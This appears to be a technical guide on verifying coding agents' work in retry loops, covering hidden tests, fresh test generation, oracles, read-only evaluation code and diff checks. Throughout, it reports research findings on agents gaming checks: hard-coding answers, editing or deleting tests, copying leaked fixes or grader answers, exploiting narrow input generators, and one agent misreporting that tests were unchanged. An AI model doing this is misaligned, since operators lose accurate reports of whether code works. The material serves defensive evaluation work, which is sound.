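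A hidden test set stays useful for many more attempts if the checker replies only "rejected" than if it names a failed requirement. Under the worst-case bound given earlier, going from ten attempts to a hundred requires about 45 more tests with a bare rejection. If the checker names one of ten requirements, going from ten attempts to just twenty requires about 445 more. The bound doesn't predict how many tests will be needed in practice.

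*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes programs that automatically rewrite an agent's instructions. Wahi's system raises a warning when a change improves the score on the cases used for development but not on a fixed set of held-out cases. This will produce many false alarms on small sets, because a real improvement of a few points could easily leave the held-out score unchanged. Most of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases.

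That rule also assumes that the loop has not become fitted to the hidden tests. To check this, the operator needs a third set of tests, a reserve built in the same way as the hidden set, whose results never reach the agent or anyone who adjusts the loop. At the start, the operator scores some finished work on both sets to learn whether they are equally hard. If they are, and later work passes the hidden set more often than the reserve, this suggests that the loop has become fitted to the hidden set. For example, suppose that of 300 recent solutions, 20 pass the hidden set but fail the reserve, while 5 do the opposite. Without any such fitting, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 250 comparisons, so the operator should replace the hidden set.

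The operator can retire individual tests from the hidden set sooner. Once a test's input or expected value has appeared in a failure message, a prompt or a shared note, the operator should move the test to the visible set, where it can still catch old faults that return. A test also stops being hidden if it has been public long enough to enter a model's training data. When the specification changes, the operator must check the hidden tests against the new version before using them again.

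### StrongDM's scenarios

Hidden checks are central to how the company StrongDM writes software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. At first the team relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that just returned "true". So the team wrote what it calls scenarios, which describe a user completing a task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase.

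A model judges the results, because much of the software contains agents and may behave differently each time. The team measures "satisfaction", the fraction of all observed runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of the outside services its software uses, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs.

The design is much like the procedure above. A scenario combines many features, the agent can't rewrite the scenario file because it can't open it, and the check uses the software as a customer would. But using a model as judge adds a weakness, since a program could pass the model's check without satisfying a person.

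There is little evidence of how well it works. McCarthy gives no defect rates, no count of faults that the scenarios caught, and no comparison with ordinary tests. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes an October 2025 visit by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools. He saw working demonstrations, including a swarm of simulated users running through scenarios, and likened the method to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective. He also questioned the cost, since StrongDM recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on model use, or about $20,000 per engineer per month. His account shows that a small team could build such a system, but not how often its scenarios let faulty software through. The team could measure that by having people examine a random sample of the software that passed.

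### Hidden tests that require unstated details

Hiding a test makes a task unfair if the specification has a gap that the agent could only work around by reading the test. Such gaps are common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

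In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct work over implementation details. For example, one bug report asked for a tool to be able to read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, the original fix for one mathematical function dealt with three faults, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

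The 59.4% rate applies to problems that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and there may be more among the problems that nobody audited. Engineers had already screened the benchmark in 2024 to remove such faults.

The audit also helps explain why performance fell when tests were hidden in ImpossibleBench, which draws on the same benchmark. An agent must supply `get_annotation` to pass, but it can learn this only by reading the tests. Unfair tests therefore likely caused some of the drop that Zhong and colleagues observed, and a project with a complete specification should see a smaller one.

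Unfair hidden tests can also reward memorization. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly request. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. An operator who saw only that the model passed would have credited it with understanding the task.

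OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Again, some tests were too strict and some task descriptions omitted requirements. Other hidden tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review led by AI agents.

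Unfair tests do more harm in a retry loop than in a benchmark, because each wrong rejection sends the agent back to change correct code. The check in the fourth step of the procedure is meant to prevent this. It works much better with a second correct solution, written by a person or model that has seen only the specification, than with a known good solution alone, since the original fix passes even the unfair `get_annotation` test. If the second solution fails a hidden test, the operator should either add the missing detail to the specification or loosen the test.

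### Keeping hidden material out of reach

An agent may find a test that the operator left out of the prompt, because copies may survive in the project's version history, in temporary files, in saved results from earlier runs or on the public web. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent repairing the automation tool Ansible that found both the official fix and the hidden tests in a folder it could read. It ran the hidden tests to confirm that the official fix would pass, then submitted that fix. In Wahi's system, agents read stored answers and scored 100% on work for which their true pass rate was 68%.

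The largest measurement is Cursor's audit of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The agent found the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and found the fix in the project's history in 9%. Of its successful solutions, 63% used a fix it had retrieved.

Cursor then closed both channels. Before each run, its software replaces the project's history with a single starting version and restores the original only when scoring begins. It also blocks the network, except for a list of sites that supply software packages. Under these conditions, Opus 4.8's pass rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the rate for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's rate fell by less than one percentage point.

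The two sets of figures suggest that the agent often looked up fixes it could have worked out itself. If 63% of its successes relied on retrieval, that is about 55 tasks in every 100, yet closing the channels reduced passes by only 14, far fewer than the audit alone would suggest. The agent seems to have solved most of the other 41 unaided.

Jain recommends these restrictions for tasks taken from public projects whose bugs have already been fixed, and points out that ordinary work may need both the history and the web. New work on private code has no published fix to hide, so it is usually enough to keep the hidden tests in a separate repository from the start, so that they never enter the history the agent can read. Package sites can also leak answers when the project is itself a public package, because a later release may contain the fix. The operator can block that one package.

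When hidden tests are added matters as much as where they are kept. In the first run of *BOBA*, the researchers scored each request by putting its hidden tests into the agent's environment, and the tests stayed in the project during later requests. In the second run, they copied the agent's work first, scored the copy, and then discarded it. Ghosh also scores a copy, and in addition gives the agent no network access and runs the hidden tests in fresh containers.

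Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested models in an environment isolated so that the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Operators should therefore expect agents to find any gap in the isolation.

Wahi suggests detecting such a gap by planting cases that no honest agent can pass. In a hidden suite, the operator could add a test that expects an arbitrary string found nowhere else, and ignore that test when deciding whether to accept the work. If the work returns the string, the agent has almost certainly read the hidden tests.

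## Generating new tests for every attempt

A fixed set of hidden tests becomes less reliable with repeated attempts because the agent learns something from each result about tests it will face again. The operator can avoid this by creating new tests after each submission. The agent cannot fit its program to tests that do not exist yet, so the checker can safely return everything about the tests it has just used, including their inputs and expected values.

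Suppose, as in the earlier worst-case bound for fixed tests, that a faulty program fails on at least 5% of inputs and the agent has ten attempts. Whatever the agent has learned about earlier tests, its next faulty program passes *n* fresh random tests with probability at most 0.95^*n*. The chance that the checker accepts a faulty program in ten attempts is then at most 10 × 0.95^*n*, or about 4.6% with 105 tests per attempt. This bound holds however detailed the failure messages are, whereas a fixed suite of the same size gives the same protection only if the checker replies "rejected" and nothing more.

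A few new tests per attempt are not enough to reliably catch hard-coding. Gabor and colleagues noticed that agents often combine a real algorithm with hard-coded answers, and that such programs pass many held-out tests. They held out at most ten tests per problem. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests 60% of the time.

The bound also requires that the agent cannot predict the tests. The checker should choose its random seed, the number that determines which inputs the generator draws, only after the agent submits. It should also prevent the agent's code from accessing any program that supplies the right answers. Even with fresh tests, the agent's code could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, so the checker should compare plain numbers or text, not objects created by that code.

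### The leap-year function with fresh tests

The special-cased leap-year function described earlier applies the rule `year % 4 == 0`, with exceptions for 1900 and 2100. It passed all five fixed tests. A checker could instead draw years like this and compare each result with Python's own `calendar.isleap`:

```python
def draw_year(rng):
    if rng.random() < 0.5:
        return 100 * rng.randint(1, 100)   # a century year
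    return rng.randint(1, 10000)           # any year
```

The function is wrong for 73 of the 100 century years in this range, so it fails about 37% of the tests. It would pass 20 fresh tests about once in 10,000 tries. Suppose the checker quotes one failing year after each rejection, and the agent adds that year to its list of exceptions. After nine rejections the list has 11 years, but the function still passes about once in 2,500 tries. Adding the quoted years works only when the list holds nearly all 75 century years that are not leap years, and by then the function is nearly correct for the whole range.

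The second half of the generator would not reliably expose this fault by itself, because it draws years uniformly and century years are rare.

### Generators with a pattern the agent can use

An agent can exploit a test generator that produces a narrow range of inputs, even when every test is new. KernelBench tests how well models write fast programs for graphics processors, and its checker uses random inputs between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that GPT-5.5 had written a program that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in the tests. The checker accepted the program because none of the test inputs were negative, and recorded a 374-fold speedup.

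The bound doesn't cover this case, because its 5% applies only to inputs the generator draws. The ReLU program never fails on positive numbers, so it does not count as faulty. Zhang and colleagues added versions of each test with the inputs tripled, divided by 100 or negated. Exploits that depended on the original range of inputs affected 11.6% of problems.

They kept the shapes of the inputs fixed because tuning a program to a known shape is ordinary optimisation. Operators also have to decide what an agent may rely on, and should state it in the specification. An agent can also infer a pattern from failure messages. If every duration in those messages is shorter than a day, the agent may never write code that handles days.

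Random inputs work best alongside deliberately designed ones. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), easily generated random inputs caught many faulty programs early but few more after that, while inputs that an agent designed kept finding new faults.

### Where the right answers come from

Generating a new input is usually easy, but the checker also needs a way to tell whether the output is correct, which software testers call an oracle. The table shows five kinds of oracle for a sorting function.

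| Source of the answer | Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reference implementation | The output matches that of a slow, simple sort | Faults that both programs share |
| Properties of every output | The output is in order and has the same elements as the input | Requirements that no property covers |
| Relation between outputs | Shuffling the input does not change the output | A function that always returns an empty list |
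| Older version | The output matches that of the last release | Faults already in that release |
| Second model | The model writes an input, such as [3, 1, 2], and the expected output | Mistakes that both models make |

A reference implementation can be much slower than the program it checks. *CP-Agent* (2026) has models write brute-force solutions to contest problems, because a correct program is often easier to write when speed doesn't matter. If no solution is known to be correct, the operator can require matching outputs from several. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) keeps a batch of 15 generated inputs only if at least two solutions return the same outputs for all 15.

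Agreement between separately written programs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they often fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) ran 48 agent-written versions of a missile-launch program on a million random inputs each. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million.

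Comparing fractional numbers with a reference requires a tolerance, and a tolerance that is too loose lets useless programs pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a task whose correct outputs were about 0.0000025. The checker allowed an error of 0.01, so a program could pass by returning zeros.

Property-based testing doesn't require an expected output for each input. A person or model writes a rule that every output must satisfy, and a library such as Hypothesis generates inputs, 100 by default, and checks whether any output breaks the rule. After that, new tests take only computer time. But the rule must be strong enough to catch wrong outputs. If it only checks that the output is in order, a sorting function that always returns an empty list will pass, however many inputs the library generates.

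A checker can detect copied answers without new expected values by comparing outputs across related versions of a task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that explained why some trains travel east, such as "it carries a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead. The list passed the ordinary check but failed after the researchers renamed the trains, while a real rule passed both times. GPT-5-mini submitted no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. A model trained against the check with renamed trains did not develop the tendency to submit them.

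### Experiments with generated properties

*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a retry loop that generates new tests in each of up to five rounds. In each round, a model writes five properties and 64 inputs, and the checker returns the shortest failing input, the program's output and the property that output violated.

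He et al. scored the final programs on hidden tests. On LiveCodeBench, the loop raised the pass rates of six models by 7 to 13 percentage points over a single attempt, and by 1.5 to 3.6 points over the best of three other repair methods. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 63.1% to 75.5%. The researchers did not count deliberate exploits, so the experiment shows that agents can use this feedback well but not how many false passes it prevents.

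Their smaller experiments also compared different kinds of failure message. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, one repair raised the pass rate from 28.1% to 32.0% when the message gave the failing input and expected output, and to 36.2% when it described the same failure as a violated property. This supports the earlier advice to name the requirement. Short examples also worked better than long ones. On easy problems, showing the shortest failing input added 13.2 points, while showing the longest added 9.1.

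Properties can also be easier for a model to get right than programs. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 63% of 100 problems but verified solutions correctly 87% of the time. Discarding properties that contradicted the public examples raised verification accuracy to 93%.

Ordinary example tests are still worth keeping alongside property-based tests. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds for 16 faulty programs. Each kind caught 11 of the 16, and together they caught 13. The researchers had first removed tests with wrong expectations, which a retry loop would not do automatically.

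### Repairs after API migrations

When a program must keep its old behaviour, its previous version can supply the expected outputs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used this method in *Accepted but Wrong* (November 2026) to study programs that needed repair after an update to Python, Node.js or the database SQLite. Some updates change a result without causing an error. One, for example, makes a priority level print as `3` instead of `Priority.HIGH`.

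In the main experiments, each repair was a choice among prepared pieces of code, so Chen and colleagues could run every possible repair and count the wrong ones that each check accepted.

| Inputs used by the check | Wrong repairs accepted | Correct repairs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Typical inputs and one edge input | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Typical inputs and up to three from a second model | 7.0% | 1.0% |

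The researchers wrote the edge input from the release note to test the documented change. The second model, GPT-5.6-luna, received the release note, the requirement and a typical example, but not the code. It generated only inputs, and the expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version of the language.

Chen and colleagues then added wrong programs that gave the right answers on typical inputs. Of 297 such programs, 31 passed the edge input, 24 passed the second model's inputs and 10 passed both. If the two checks missed programs independently, only two or three would have passed both, so the checks tend to miss the same programs. Using both checks still let through only a third as many wrong programs as the edge input alone. Most of the ten had a slightly wrong limit or a condition that applied too broadly. Inputs just above and just below each documented limit should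 catch many of these.

The checks used the same inputs throughout, so the study shows that well-chosen inputs help but doesn't show that regenerating them does. When models wrote whole programs, the benefit varied by model. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on a typical input, the edge input reduced the share accepted from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are based on only 23 wrong programs.

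As a safeguard, Chen and colleagues asked the second model to mark inputs for which the old answer no longer applied, and then left those inputs out. But the model tended to mark the inputs that exposed the change, and the check accepted 15.7% of wrong repairs, compared with 7.0% without the safeguard.

### Wrong expected answers

Asking a model for expected outputs as well as inputs is much riskier. In the whole-program experiment, each model also wrote tests with the outputs it expected. These tests rejected 65% of gpt-oss-20b's correct programs, 49% of qwen3.6's and 13% of GPT-5.6-luna's. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) found that outputs proposed by two small Qwen models matched those of accepted programs for only 28% to 59% of inputs.

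When each attempt faces many tests, even a low error rate in the expected answers can often make correct programs fail. If 1% of expected answers are wrong, a correct program passes all 105 tests only 35% of the time. With an error rate of 0.1%, it passes 90% of the time. A checker that runs 105 fresh tests per attempt therefore needs a reliable reference, an older version or well-checked properties, and cannot depend on a model's guesses.

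Properties can be wrong too. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) had two tools use Claude Opus 5 to test ten established programs, including PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They sampled 30 failures from each tool, and 9 of the first tool's and 4 of the second's were real faults. The share would probably be higher for new agent-written code, which has more faults. The better tool was still useful to people who could sort through its reports, and maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs. But a retry loop with nobody sorting the failures would have passed the false alarms to the agent.

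*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends measuring both the share of correct programs a test suite rejects and the share of faulty ones it catches. An operator who already checks hidden tests against correct solutions, as recommended earlier, only needs to add several programs with planted faults.

The model that writes the tests should see the specification but not the agent's program. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which writing tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests caught from 25% to about 14%. Using a different model for the tests may matter less than using a strong one. On 21 tasks for which all the models wrote usable inputs, Chen and colleagues found that inputs from the model that made the repair missed 16% of its wrong repairs, compared with 19% for inputs from other models. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs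 generally worked best, whichever model made the repair. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs a separate test.

### Lucky passes and failures that disappear

Fresh tests make verdicts vary. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 105 random tests 35% of the time. With a fixed suite, submitting it again changes nothing. With fresh tests, ten submissions of the same program have a 98.6% chance of at least one acceptance. Regeneration can therefore be worse than a fixed suite at catching rare faults, unless the operator takes some precautions:

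1. Save every failing input, along with its expected answer, the seed and the version of the generator. In *CodeContests+* (2025), the same command and seed always produce the same test. Saving the input as well protects against later changes to the generator.
2. Replay saved failures on every later attempt as visible tests, alongside the fresh ones. An unchanged program will then fail again. The agent may special-case the replayed inputs, but it must still pass the fresh tests.
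3. Run a larger batch once, after the loop accepts a program. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would pass 1,000 more tests about once in 23,000 tries. If it fails, a person should review it, because another retry would give it another chance to pass by luck.
4. Run each new test several times on a known good solution, and discard it if the verdict changes.

The fourth precaution deals with tests that can give different results on the same input. In the migration study, a model proposed delays of 0.049 and 0.051 seconds for a program with a deadline of 0.05 seconds, so small variations in the computer's speed could change the result. Saving the seed would not have helped, because the input was the same each time.

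### Tasks with no cheap source of answers

Some tasks have neither an older version nor a simple reference. If an agent is building a new billing system, writing a second one to check it may take as much work as the task. The operator can still generate tests for parts of the work, such as a rule that the charges on an invoice add up to its total. A system that charged every customer nothing would satisfy that rule, so the operator also needs fixed hidden tests with known charges.

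Naziri and colleagues faced a similar problem when testing software that runs language models, because a prompt has no single correct response. Their tests checked whether a response stayed the same when the software handled other requests at the same time. Such tests can reveal faults in how the software handles requests, but they don't measure the quality of the response.

Other programs do not show the behaviour that a test needs to check. The manual for cronie, a program that runs scheduled jobs, explains which lines in its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie's output does not show how it read a line. Cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, so Claude Opus 5 wrote a test that put 1,000 settings before the line in question. Cronie would then report an error only if it read that line as another setting.

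## Protecting test files and checking edits to evaluation code

Fresh and hidden tests are of little use if the agent can change the evaluation code. The operator can make this code read-only, run it from a clean copy that the agent never touches, and check the agent's diff before accepting the work.

### What counts as evaluation code

The table lists the evaluation code for the duration task used earlier.

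| Part | Example | Access for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | `test_durations.py` | Read-only |
| Fixtures (data and set-up that tests share) | A file of sample durations | Read-only |
| Configuration | Which tests to run, time limits, rounding tolerances | Read-only |
| Dependencies (packages that the tests need) | The installed version of pytest | Read-only, at fixed versions |
| Scoring scripts | The script that runs pytest and returns "accepted" or "rejected" | None |
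| Reference answers | Saved outputs, or a slow program known to be correct | None |

Listing the files the agent may change, and protecting the rest, is safer than listing the files it may not change. If the operator forgets to permit a file, the agent hits an error and someone adds the file, but nobody may notice a file missing from a protected list. *BAITBENCH*, the set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, lets agents experiment in a single program file. Its instructions forbid installing new packages or changing the scorer, the task settings, the dependency list or either data file.

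### Read-only files and clean copies

If the test files are read-only, the agent can still run the tests and learn from them, and any attempt to edit them fails at once. But the agent can run almost any command in that environment, so this protection works only if the permissions hold. The operator can avoid relying on them by copying out the agent's work and testing it in a fresh environment, as in Ghosh's experiments. The operator should copy only the files the agent may change, and supply the evaluation code and the original versions of the dependencies separately.

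*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the benchmark's software copies the tests into the agent's environment just before running them. The paper favors giving agents unrestricted access while they work, because restricted permissions can make a task harder in uninteresting ways. It also cites an audit of five public benchmarks in which more than 15% of the tasks were open to exploits.

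The two controls work best together. If the checker relies only on a clean copy of the tests, an agent may edit its local tests, see them pass, and waste an attempt on a program that the checker rejects.

### What read-only tests prevented in ImpossibleBench

Zhong and colleagues compared full access, read-only access and hidden tests on the impossible SWE-bench tasks. In the read-only condition, they restored any edited test files before scoring, so the scoring in effect used a clean copy. With read-only access, models regained the performance they had lost on ordinary tasks when the tests were hidden. Edited tests no longer produced false passes, but special-casing and overridden comparisons still did.

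The benefit depends on how a model cheats. On the conflicting tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their false passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four routes. On the one-off tasks, where a single special case is enough to pass, the OpenAI models mostly wrote special cases, while the others still mostly edited the tests.

These shares give a rough estimate of how often the models would still pass if they could not edit tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks. Without the passes that relied on edited tests, it would have passed fewer than about 11%. GPT-5 passed 54%, and its other three routes together made up more than 42% of its false passes, so it would still have passed at least 23%. The estimate counts each false pass under one route and assumes that an agent that cannot edit tests does not try another route. In a retry loop it may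 well try one, since each rejection prompts another attempt.

The shares also depend on how a classifier model sorted the transcripts, and they may differ for newer models. Protecting the test files would not have prevented any of the false passes in Ghosh's later tests, because those passes all relied on special cases.

### A protected scorer with readable answers

Read-only access stops an agent from changing the answers but not from using them. In *BAITBENCH*, the scorer was read-only, but agents could open a file containing the correct answers for the public test set, and the only safeguard was an instruction not to use them. Judge models classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

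But most of that hacking did not require the answer file. In two of the three tasks, the training data overlapped with the test data, so an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. The judges found reward hacking in 82.5% and 72.5% of runs on those tasks. In the third task, the labels were random, and agents frequently read the answer file to score candidate models. The judges counted only 16.3% of these runs as hacking because their instructions excluded cases where the final program did not depend on the leak. *BAITBENCH* is therefore good evidence that a read-only scorer is not enough, but it is a poor measure of the harm done by readable answers.

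Adding a rule against leakage and similar shortcuts to the instructions did not solve the problem either. The average rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, although that rise could be due to chance.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the two protections separately. They ran scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks, with 120 runs per condition for each of two models.

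| Protection | Edits to the scorer succeed | Reading held-out data succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring from a clean copy | 0% | 100% |
| Blocking access to held-out data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The design nearly guarantees this result, but it does confirm that neither protection replaces the other. When the models chose their own edits, they tried to change the scorer in half of the runs and never tried to read the held-out data. The models were small and weak, so that rate is little evidence of how current agents behave. There were also two agent designs, so a rate of exactly one half could mean that one design always tried to edit the scorer and the other never did.

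Scoring from a clean copy increased the typical running time by 25% to 31% in those runs, but a control agent that made no edits took only about 2% longer under both protections. The detectors raised no false alarms on the control, but because it changed nothing, this does not show whether they would flag legitimate edits.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* has better evidence from capable agents. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It came across an index prepared for the grader and copied the answers from it. When the researcher removed o3's access to the folder containing the index, it solved the task honestly.

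Across 13 models, four measures together lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Protected files and stricter checks on the format of submissions cut exploits by 41.5% on their own, and reduced file access cut them by 36.9%. The other two measures were verifying each step of the work and randomising intermediate outputs.

Under the break-even rule, losing 0.4 successes to prevent 5.7 exploits is worthwhile if a false pass does at least 0.07 times as much harm as a genuine solution does good. That threshold is too low, because some exploits, including o3's, still produced the right answer. If only one exploit in ten were a false pass, the threshold would be 0.7, and most operators would still accept the trade.

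### Checking the diff

A clean copy cannot detect a special case in the agent's own program, and it gets in the way when a task requires new or changed tests. The operator can handle both with a check of the diff before acceptance:

1. **Apply path rules.** A script sorts the changed files into those the agent may change, those that need review and those it may never change. *ADAPT* (2026), an agent that writes tests for code changes, has a simple version of such rules. It may not modify any existing source or test file, and it adds its tests only to new files provided for them.
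2. **Compare the test runs.** The script lists which tests pytest collected, ran and skipped before and after the change. It should compare names as well as totals, because one deleted test and one new test leave the total unchanged. It should also flag any test that has lost all its assertions.
3. **Judge what remains.** A model or a person receives the specification, the old and new versions of each changed test, and the changes to the program. For every changed expectation, the reviewer must name the requirement that justifies it. The reviewer also looks for special cases in the program.

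The script should establish which files changed, even if a model judges what the changes mean. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to check educational software and report on its tests before release. The tests had required two different answers for the input 900, and a senior engineer had loosened the failing check so that it accepted either answer. Only a curriculum board was allowed to change the file containing that check. Claude noticed the looser check but told the person releasing the software that the tests had not changed. This is a single case, but a path rule would have caught the edit regardless of its purpose.

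### One test file, two edits

Suppose `to_seconds` used to treat a number without a unit as seconds, and the operator now asks for such input to raise an error. The existing test for "90" has to change. While making the change, the agent breaks its handling of mixed units, so that "1h30m" gives 3600 instead of 5400. It then edits two tests in the same file:

```diff
 def test_number_without_unit():
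-    assert to_seconds("90") == 90
+    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
+        to_seconds("90")

 def test_mixed_units():
-    assert to_seconds("1h30m") == 5400
+    assert to_seconds("1h30m") >= 3600
```

The path rule flags the file but cannot separate the two edits. The comparison of test runs finds nothing, because pytest collects the same tests, skips none, and each test still checks something. The operator can learn more by running both versions of each test on both versions of the program:

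| Test | On the old program | On the agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Number without unit, original | Passes | Fails |
| Number without unit, edited | Fails | Passes |
| Mixed units, original | Passes | Fails |
| Mixed units, edited | Passes | Passes |

The edited test for "90" passes on the new program and fails on the old one, so it detects the requested change. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) uses this criterion for a successful test update. The edited test for mixed units passes on both programs, so it does not test new behaviour. The original mixed-units test fails on the agent's program, and nothing in the request explains the failure. The operator should keep the first edit, restore the original mixed-units test and return the work to the agent.

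This comparison can miss incorrect edits and flag honest ones. If the agent had written `== 3600`, the edited test would have failed on the old program and passed on the new one, just like the legitimate update. Only the specification shows that 3600 is wrong, so the third step of the diff check is necessary. An honest edit that only renames a test would fail the criterion because the test passes on both programs, and even the best agents in *TestEvo-Bench* produced successful updates on only about 74% of tasks. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to read the edit, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated.

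### Three ways to detect a false pass

Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors in EvilGenie: file-edit detection, held-out tests and a model acting as a judge. The agents could read and edit everything in the working folder, including the tests. The table gives the results for 145 well-posed contest problems.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
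|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Modified a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Another nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected valid answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. No agent edited the test files for these problems.

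File-edit detection performed badly. It missed every hard-coded answer. On the well-posed problems, Gemini made all six edits and deletions, and its program was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues think the deletions came from training the model to clean up its own temporary files. If the operator scores from a clean copy of the files, deletions like these do no harm, and an alarm about them only wastes a reviewer's time.

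These results look very different from those in ImpossibleBench, where most of the Claude models' false passes involved edited tests. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model has more reason to edit a test when the test is wrong than when it is just too strict. An operator who finds many test edits may therefore have many faulty tests.

Held-out tests caught more, rejecting nine programs for the well-posed problems that had passed the visible tests. Two had hard-coded answers, three used heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so they count those four as false alarms, but an operator would usually want to reject them too. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests.

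The model judge was given the problem and the final program, but not the tests. On Codex's and Claude Code's well-posed problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and two older models made no errors. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems, and some misses may have gone unnoticed because people reviewed only 27 solutions, nearly all of them flagged by a detector. GPT-5 missed two cases on a problem with an incorrect test. Without access to that test, it could have classified code written to pass the test as an honest mistake. A reviewer should therefore be given the tests as well as the program.

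Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large projects than on short contest programs, as monitors that read whole transcripts do. They cite results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of reward hacks and flagged 4.6% of honest runs. About 2.3% of GPT-5's runs in METR's evaluation were hacks. At those rates, 1,000 runs would produce about 19 correct alarms and 45 false ones. A person who spent five minutes on each alarm would need a little over five hours to read them all.

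### How often agents change tests in real projects

The burden of a diff check also depends on how often honest work touches existing tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests (sets of changes accepted into a project) from 391 Java projects. Agents had helped with 18,375 of these pull requests. Those added new tests more often, and modified or deleted existing tests less often, than pull requests of similar size in the same project that showed no sign of an agent.

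A rule that blocked every change to an existing test would still obstruct a lot of legitimate work. In a typical project, about 45% of the agent-supported pull requests that changed both program code and tests modified an existing test with no detected link to the changed program code. These make up roughly a fifth of all agent-supported pull requests, and the rule would also block pull requests that modified only linked tests.

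Most of these edits need little attention. Agents removed or rewrote an assertion in about 14% of the tests they modified, almost the same share as people did. A test lost all its assertions in 0.79% of cases with agents and 0.49% without, so an alert for this would rarely fire. These cases were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless, since a programmer can move a check into a shared helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than people. They studied only merged work, so the figures exclude any weakened tests that reviewers rejected.

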